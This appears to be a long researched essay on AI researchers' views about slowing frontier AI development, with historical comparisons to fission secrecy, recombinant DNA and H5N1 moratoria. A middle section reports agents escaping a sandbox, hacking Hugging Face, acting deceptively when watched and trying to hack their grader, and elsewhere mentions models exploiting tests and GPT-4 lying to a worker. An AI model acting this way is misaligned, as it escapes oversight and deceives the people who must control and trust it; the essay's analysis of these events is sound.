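Outside rules have sometimes worked well. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, a rule meant to stop them from hiding unwelcome results. Registrations in the main American database rose by 73% between May and October of that year. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated, the US government made review boards a condition of public funding for research on human subjects. Most researchers who study people now treat such review as an ordinary part of the job.

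In both cases, somebody controlled something researchers needed, either publication or money, and the rule also applied to the researchers' competitors. Complying was also fairly easy, which stopping work on a frontier model would not be. The review boards show how an extrinsic measure can become an intrinsic one, because people who work under a rule for years come to see it as part of doing the job properly. They also show how a rule can decay, and Bernstein and colleagues warn that complying with regulation can turn into "ethical window dressing".

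Anthropic is a harder case for Baum's argument. Many of its employees want to build safe AI, say so in public and work among colleagues who agree, which is roughly what his intrinsic measures aim to create. Yet several of them say they are racing anyway. Evidently, people can want AI to be safe without wanting less of it, or wanting it later, when a competitor is close behind. Extrinsic measures may also be more welcome than Baum's premise implies. A rule that bound every company would not force someone like Ilse to act against her wishes, and it would remove her main reason for continuing.

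### Two attempts to build ethics into AI research

The AI field has tried milder requirements of its own. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of its largest conferences, required every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and consequences for society. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of this section, and researchers with theoretical papers could state that they foresaw no consequences. Some researchers welcomed the requirement, while others complained that they had neither the training nor the information to predict how people would use a general method. Some statements were much more specific than others. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included a question about negative social impacts.

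Bernstein and colleagues consider ethics requirements like those at NeurIPS worthwhile, but point out that they take effect at the end of a project, when the researchers have already settled on their data, models and methods. Their own scheme at Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review, begins when researchers apply for money. Applicants to a large AI funding programme submit a short statement of the main risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields including medicine, philosophy and computer science then comments, sometimes over several rounds, and the programme releases the grant only once the review is complete.

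For example, a team building a system to keep students from dropping out might realise that it could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to retain. The team could then recruit a specialist in marginalised communities and test how well the system works for different groups.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. All of the large ones and 29% of the smaller ones went through at least one round of discussion. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, how representative the data were, and dual use, meaning a technology can be used for harm as well as good. In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, and many wanted more guidance.

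This is good evidence that researchers accept some outside review. The findings could be biased, because the people who designed the scheme also reported on it and applicants who hope for future grants have a reason to sound agreeable, though researchers outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews. The larger limitation is that the panel aimed to improve projects and only rarely recommended against funding them. Researchers who gladly accept advice on how to do their work might react very differently to a panel that told them to stop.

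### When researchers refuse

Researchers do sometimes refuse work, especially when they object to a specific use. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In response, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Opposition depended on the type of military work. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on such weapons, only 6% strongly opposed them working on algorithms for military logistics.

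Respondents risked nothing by saying this in a survey, so 31% is probably well above the share who would leave. But a small minority can change what a company does. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, about 4% of the workforce, signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a computer vision project for the US Department of Defense. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

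Work on AGI is harder to refuse than work on a weapon. A better training method may help both a doctor and a hacker, and the feared catastrophe has not happened, so there is no single contract to protest against. A researcher may also be more likely to feel betrayed when her employer decides to build weapons than when it continues the work it hired her to do.

Even so, some researchers left frontier companies in the autumn of 2026 over the general direction of the work. One was Coxon, who had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model). Another was Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue.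 Benton chose to check the companies from outside, which an employee cannot do.

Both men thought restraint was achievable. Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, and Benton believed people could build the technical means to manage the pace of progress, though he doubted the political will. Two resignations can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that people act on a danger when they expect their action to make a difference.

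### Leaving or staying

On 8 October Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. He granted that employees have better information and more resources than the public, and said he did not judge those who stayed. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

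The usual reply to calls for researchers to quit is that the cautious people would leave and the others would be in charge. The writer Scott Alexander supports a worldwide pause but opposes what he calls SURA, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes this as the view that safety-minded employees should quit whatever their role and however their company compares with its rivals. If no pause comes, Alexander wants the leading companies to have the best possible safety teams. In the same spirit, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains Carlsmith's move from a charitable funder to a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character.

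Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that researchers worried about existential risk should not refuse safety jobs, because talented engineers are queuing up for them and whoever takes the post instead will not care about that risk. One reader objected that if someone equally good would do the job, a worried researcher could work where only worried people apply, such as at an understaffed independent evaluator. The same reader doubted that replacements are so easy to find, having seen some of these posts go unfilled or go to weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that an equally skilled replacement would do different work, concentrating on releasing the current model instead of on methods that might also control much stronger ones.

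That answer is reasonable for safety research, where researchers' motives shape which problems they choose. It is much less convincing for someone like Ilse, whose job is to make models more capable and whose worries hardly affect the result. Halberstadt concedes that he cannot clearly explain why his argument would not also justify frontier research.

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He accepts that extreme forms of the campaign could weaken safety work if no pause comes, but thinks that people who quit and explain why do more good than harm. Coxon's resignation offers some support, since Antonin reports that it drew more than 115 million views and that lawmakers then called for regulation. Later resignations may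 attract less attention, though, and attention does not necessarily slow development.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to a premise that many people who stay at AI companies rely on. Alexander's fallback plan is for the more careful companies to stay ahead of the rest and use their lead to make AI safe. Buterin replies that any rival can also believe it is the good side and must therefore go faster. He asks people to act in ways that would still make the world better if everyone did the same. His objection is strong against people who stay to help their company win, but weaker against a safety researcher who would be happy for every company to employ people like her.

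The case for staying also assumes that cautious employees speak up. Halberstadt's critic thought that most people on safety teams do not do so loudly, but there are signs of argument inside the companies. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. Some of the debate is about whether to train new models at all.

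Halberstadt advises anyone who takes a safety job to announce beforehand what would make them resign, so that friends can hold them to it, and to coordinate with colleagues if they decide to resign. This would partly protect against motivated reasoning, because the researcher would choose the limit before the salary and the company's outlook could shift it.

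## What do research communities disagree about when a slowdown is proposed?

People who argue over whether to leave AI companies mostly agree that restraint would be good. Many other researchers oppose a slowdown, or would accept one but distrust those proposing it. Their reasons sometimes conflict. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, says company leaders are "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent", according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, calls the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Both could be partly right, since the same warning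 can impress investors and frighten other people.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative to the emergency view. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Such technologies can have major effects, but a new capability changes little until people and organisations learn to use it. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to gain much from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories first.

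Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. In their view, some of the industry's harshest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives in assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Those critics therefore see slowing capabilities as the main protection. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI's harms, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

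They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", and object only when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, for example when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The main weakness of the argument is that institutions slow AI only where somebody has to adopt it. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but a company can use a new model to build the next one on the day it finishes training, and a hacker needs nobody's permission to use one. Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this. The July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring.

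Researchers can measure, at least roughly, how close such a discontinuity is. Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, and the team sees a growing gap between performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR, however, estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, which suggests the discontinuity is closer. The two findings are compatible, because AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online rebuttal, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect whether it is correct.

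### Extinction and present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected the letter. It argued that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it, and called for regulation focused on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

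They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help distinguish real from synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She added that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

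These critics make one argument about attention and another about responsibility. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the first the distraction argument. The critics say that because money, talent and public attention are limited, devoting them to an improbable catastrophe leaves less for people already harmed by biased or faulty systems, many of them from marginalised groups.

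Some evidence contradicts the claim that warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract the public from present harms. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about such risks did not make participants less concerned about those harms. Extinction hasn't crowded out researchers' other worries either, since only 3.4% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named existential risk first. The claim is stronger for research funding, because a grant for studying deceptive models can't also pay for a study of biased hiring software.

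The argument about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, argues that companies shift responsibility onto their tools by describing them as intelligent enough to destroy humanity on their own. Ringer wants the public to hold the people who decided to build these tools accountable. Gebru similarly accuses company leaders of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws.

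Some executives may well hope for that result, but it does not follow from the warning. A tiger's owner is generally liable for the damage it does, even if the owner was careful, because tigers are hard to control. If advanced AI is as dangerous as the companies say, they should face stricter liability than the makers of ordinary software. People who believe the warnings and those who consider them hype could therefore support the same liability law.

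People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can also support restraint. In August 2026 Emily Bender, another of the four, announced a newsletter about leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm "AI" resistance (Bender 2026, social media post). She seems to want much less AI than Amodei does, though she rejects his reasons.

Safety researchers, for their part, complain that an engineer told to make a model "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change in its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. It has some force for technical work but much less for policy, where a law requiring companies to publish their training data or pay their data workers properly is clear enough to follow.

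AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 used only the safety vocabulary, 2,959 used only the ethics vocabulary, and 609 used both. Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Removing the 400 best-connected authors from the network raised the figure to 90.7%, so the links between the communities depend on relatively few people.

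But researchers can agree without collaborating. A statistician who studies biased lending has little reason to write a paper with an engineer who studies deceptive agents, even if they admire each other's work. By the study's own keyword count, 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used both vocabularies, which suggests that many can follow the other side's work even if they seldom join in it.

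### Accidents or warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period, and they acted deceptively when they appeared aware that people might detect them.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he considers "totally preventable." He said the agents did what OpenAI had asked and that their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed."

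LeCun is right that a properly sealed sandbox would have prevented the break-in. His claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is more doubtful. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to the task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that graded them. LeCun may mean that they were pursuing a high score, which was the goal OpenAI had given them. In that case, he and Amodei agree about the facts but disagree about how reassuring they are.

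A poorly secured sandbox can explain how the agents got out, but not why they hid what they were doing. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, a September panel discussion, the political scientist Rob Reich said the apparent deception worried him more than the coordination. Surya Ganguli, who studies the physics of neural networks, thought large groups of interacting models could develop properties that no single model has, and that the science of such groups had barely begun.

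Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He estimates that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident did not demonstrate this, and Amodei has a policy to promote. He also reports that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame the problem on one badly run company.

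Even if LeCun is right about the cause, a slowdown could still be justified. The Boeing 737 MAX's badly designed flight-control system was an engineering failure, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months while Boeing fixed it. LeCun says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so one could reasonably conclude that those labs should learn it before training models that are better at hacking. He and Amodei disagree about whether engineers will improve containment faster than models improve at escaping. Independent testers could collect evidence on this by using each company's newest model to attack its sandboxes.

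### Who gains from a slowdown

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Gebru told Democracy Now! that capture "is actually happening" behind the talk of extinction. Duran (2026) asks in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

Much academic research depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November post in which LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers to get open models outlawed and "stay in control." Anthropic denies having sought a ban. LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. Amodei was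 right about that, which makes open research vulnerable to any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. Such a requirement would rule out open release altogether.

Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading companies depends on how it works. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up might have to close. A ceiling on the capabilities of the best models would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would restrict the leader first and let others catch up. Universities train models far below the frontier, so a high ceiling would not affect them at first. If the ceiling never moved, though, computing would eventually become cheap enough for universities to reach it, and it would restrict them too.

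People on both sides have commercial interests, and dismissing arguments for that reason alone would exclude almost everyone prominent in the debate. Amodei's company might gain from rules that suit it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the advice of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was to "run as fast as you can". Nvidia sells the chips that a fast race consumes. LeCun chairs a new AI company, AMI Labs.

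Some critics accept that the company leaders are sincere about the danger. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he says there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the chief executives, but that they do believe they risk losing control of the technology.

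In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also thinks Amodei is sincere and agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also finds that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic.

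Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for a job at the company. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books.

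Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei only wants the public to trust the industry, since Amodei has asked governments to make evaluators compulsory at every frontier company. Until they do, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted voluntarily. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) also gave critics material when it reported in November that the company's development had sped up despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei could reply that a company that slowed down alone would merely fall behind. That is plausible, but a company with no intention of slowing down would give the same reply. Karpf's argument leads to public control over the pace of development, which might well be slower than the companies would choose.

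### Lives lost to delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who shares his forecast has to count the people who would die of those diseases during a slowdown, and many AI researchers consider this the best moral argument for speed.

Whether a slowdown would save lives depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how long it delays AI's benefits. As a rough calculation, if AI would eventually prevent five million deaths a year, about half as many as cancer now causes, a slowdown that postponed this by two years would lead to ten million preventable deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about eight billion deaths, so the slowdown would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.125 percentage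 points.

Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, expected a two-year delay to reduce the risk by five percentage points, or 400 million lives. The medical argument would fail for her even if AI ended all death, since about 60 million people die each year, or 120 million over the delay. Someone who thought the delay would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points, or four million lives, should oppose it. Serious people defend a range of estimates that includes both figures, so the dispute about medicine is mostly about the third proposition, that slowing down would lower the risk.

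A two-year delay in AI would also not necessarily delay cures by two years, because new drugs have to pass clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI helps find the molecule. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck, but complain that people usually end the discussion there instead of asking how to make testing faster. Faster testing would save lives whether or not frontier development slowed.

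A slowdown could also exempt specialised medical systems. That would preserve most of the benefit if such systems are enough to find the cures, but much less if the cures require general AI scientists, which a slowdown would hold back. Amodei expects more from AI in medicine than most people do, but still supports pacing.

### Wasted time and sudden jumps

Amodei supports slowing down now but thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. But that year's letter proposing a pause, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked AI labs and independent experts to use the time to develop and implement shared safety protocols for advanced AI. That work does not require a dangerous model to experiment on. A government can train inspectors, write a law on reporting incidents and decide who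 may enter a company's offices before there is much to inspect. By September 2026 Amodei was asking for common safety standards and independent evaluators, and both would have been further along if companies had started on them in 2023.

His claim holds up better for alignment research. The models of 2026 hide their actions and exploit flaws in their tests without being coaxed, so researchers can study such behaviour directly. Even here he overstates the contrast with earlier models. In a test before GPT-4's release, which involved some human help, the model told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Researchers could have learned something from even this crude deception.

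A pause in 2023 would probably have taught researchers little about dangerous agents but given institutions useful time to prepare. It would have lasted only six months, and nobody could have enforced it. Still, "too early" is a risky reason to delay a pause, because people can recognise the right moment mainly in hindsight, and the head of a company can always say that it has not yet come.

Other opponents think a pause would be harmful because capabilities might jump when it ends, leaving people less time to adjust than steady progress would. While training is stopped, chipmakers would keep producing chips and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. If the computing power available to a developer doubled each year, the first training run after a two-year pause could be four times as large as the last one before it.

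This is a problem for a pause that ends all at once. But the leap would probably leave developers slightly short of where they would have been without the pause, since companies buy fewer chips when they cannot use them, and people would have had two more years to prepare for it. Raising the permitted level in steps would avoid most of the leap, which is one advantage of pacing over a pause. The objection is most serious if a pause collapses unexpectedly, because then nobody would control how fast the permitted level rises.

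### Interviews on automated AI research

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about several of these disputes. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously done so, nine were at universities, three were elsewhere in industry and two were at nonprofits.

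Twenty of the 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or regulate it, and six mentioned the concentration of power. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but participants in 16 interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Limited computing power was the constraint they mentioned most often.

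Company researchers generally saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while university researchers more often expected large obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

The interviewees had several explanations for this split. A former company researcher said that people inside had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Others noted that firm believers tend to join the companies, and that investors reward exaggeration. At universities, scepticism is a habit and safer for a career. One student said that a person who raised these scenarios there might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These explanations concern incentives as much as evidence, which suggests that neither group is a neutral judge. Events since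 the interviews have supported the company researchers' view on coding and mathematics, but not yet on open-ended research.

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, while a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting such systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. If they are right, outsiders will never see the most important systems.

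Participants were divided over red lines, and even supporters saw three difficulties with them:

- **Definition.** A limit that is precise enough to test, such as a score on a benchmark, may have little to do with the danger. A vaguer limit, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure.
- **Enforcement.** One company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was complying, and others feared that enforcement would require intolerable surveillance.
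- **Timing.** A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be useless. A company researcher predicted that any threshold chosen in advance would look "pretty silly" afterwards.

A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The description is fair, because a crude rule is hard for even a clever company to argue its way around.

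Transparency was much more popular. Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured some form of it, such as requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked, though the others may have wanted both.

The sample was not random, so "20 of 25" can't be used to estimate what share of all AI researchers would agree. Field and colleagues chose many participants because they had published on related subjects, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher did the thematic coding alone. Anthropic's model Claude classified the transcripts for the paper's charts, including the one on how seriously participants took the risk. The interviews are most useful for the reasons people gave, which a questionnaire would have missed.

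### Where a joint demand could start

Transparency has the broadest support of any demand across these camps. The *Stochastic Parrots* statement called for it in 2023, and so did most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed two years later. The Stanford panellists wanted both transparency and independent testing. Kapoor and colleagues need better evidence on recursive self-improvement to test their theory, and the companies hold much of it. Karpf would want any evaluators to have government backing.

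A law that could satisfy all of them might require frontier companies to report serious incidents, what their internal models can do, and how much of their research is done by AI. Evaluators not paid by the companies would check the reports, and the companies would be liable for damage their systems cause. Such a law would give safety researchers early warning and ethics scholars an identifiable party to hold responsible. Even LeCun's diagnosis suggests that evaluators could usefully inspect the sandboxes.

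However, people use the word "transparency" to mean different things. An ethics scholar may mean disclosure about training data and the workers who label it, while a safety researcher may mean disclosure about an unreleased model that writes its own successor's code. A joint demand would have to name both. It would not slow development by itself, since a company can publish an alarming report and carry on. The parties would eventually have to decide what happens after such a report, which would reopen the argument about red lines. A possible compromise is to agree in advance on who may order a halt and let that body judge when one is necessary. This would suit researchers who dislike fixed thresholds, if they trust that body.

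Choosing signatories could be as difficult as agreeing on the wording. Bender and Gebru are unlikely to sign a letter with Amodei, and some company scientists would hesitate to sign a text that describes their work as hype. These groups might therefore attract more support by calling for the same law in separate statements than in a single letter.

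## Have scientists in other fields agreed to hold back their research?

Scientists have occasionally held back work in their own field because they feared its consequences. The five best-known attempts, one in physics and four in biology, range from a plan that failed within weeks because of one laboratory to a norm that, as far as anyone knows, everyone has followed.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

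The physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build one. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and interviews to reconstruct his campaign. In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists considered his ideas unworkable and secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected this response, writing that action would seem premature to many people until it was "too late to take any action".

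In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium nuclei could split. If each one released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result could be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real.

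By mid-March they had found that fission does release neutrons. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to accept a majority decision. The Columbia physicists asked their journal to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, the only other group doing similar experiments. They proposed that physicists submit papers as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, while journals held off printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Senior British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, who doubted the secret would keep.

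Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He believed in open science, and his team thought that a bomb was many years away but that industrial nuclear power was much closer, and they needed to publish first to win funding for it. They also did not believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were promoting. Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy, and a mistaken press report led the French team to think that Americans had already published the main result. In the terms of the AGI debate, Joliot doubted both that the risk was severe and that others would hold back.

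His team's next paper, in April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Weart thinks Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have repeated the French measurements.

American physicists did achieve secrecy a year later. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, who sat on a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates, so nobody would lose credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any order from the government. The physicists agreed because France was falling to the German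 army, though their principles had not changed much. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

The secrecy probably mattered, because German scientists later got wrong a measurement that Fermi had already withheld at a colleague's request, and they abandoned a promising reactor design. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, Smyth lists Fermi among those who instigated the early efforts at secrecy and government support, though Weart says Fermi agreed to secrecy only reluctantly.

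But these physicists continued their research and only restricted its publication. Their secrecy helped keep the bomb from Germany while the United States built one. Similarly, an AI company that stops publishing its methods withholds information from rivals but may not be developing AI any more slowly.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The 11 signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique, so some of them were asking to delay their own work. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's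 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous ones should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California treated patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval, he lost some of his NIH funding. By then the agency had begun relaxing the rules, because the feared accidents had not happened. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium,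 came to regard it as a mistake.

These researchers gave up fairly little by holding back. They could do other experiments in the meantime, and most of them depended on public grants and on publishing in journals, where others would notice a violation. Little money was involved yet. Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium, and the patent eventually earned more than $250 million, but Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976. Paul Berg, who led the appeal, wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many scientists work for private companies.

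Critics of Asilomar say that the scientists defined the problem narrowly to keep control of it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing progress and discussing how to deal with "the potential biohazards of this work". The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Biologists are the experts on laboratory safety, but the public has as much right as they do to decide whether anyone should redesign living things. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject over the next few years and passed none.

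Inf'OGM, a French group critical of genetically modified organisms, makes a similar complaint about both the 1975 meeting and its 2025 anniversary conference, which it describes as closed-door events. (A meeting at Asilomar in 2017 produced a set of principles for AI.)

The criticism is right about who made the decisions, but the narrow agenda also helped the meeting succeed. The 150 people there could agree about containment in a few days, but they were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings. Scientists who draft limits on AI face the same choice between a narrow agenda and a broad one. An agreement on preventing AI systems from escaping test environments would be easier to reach than one that also covered jobs and corporate power, but it would leave out what many critics care about most.

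### Transmissible influenza, 2012–2013

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would pause such work. They wanted time to explain its benefits and safety to the public and to let governments review their policies. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*.

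In January 2013, 40 scientists declared an end to their moratorium on research with modified H5N1 viruses. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that they supported resuming work only in countries that had addressed the biosafety issues. HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013) notes that the United States had not yet done so, and research there stayed on hold. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that Fouchier stressed that everyone who had signed the original letter also signed the one restarting the work. An editorial in *Nature* argued that the scientists had not resolved the question of risk and benefit.

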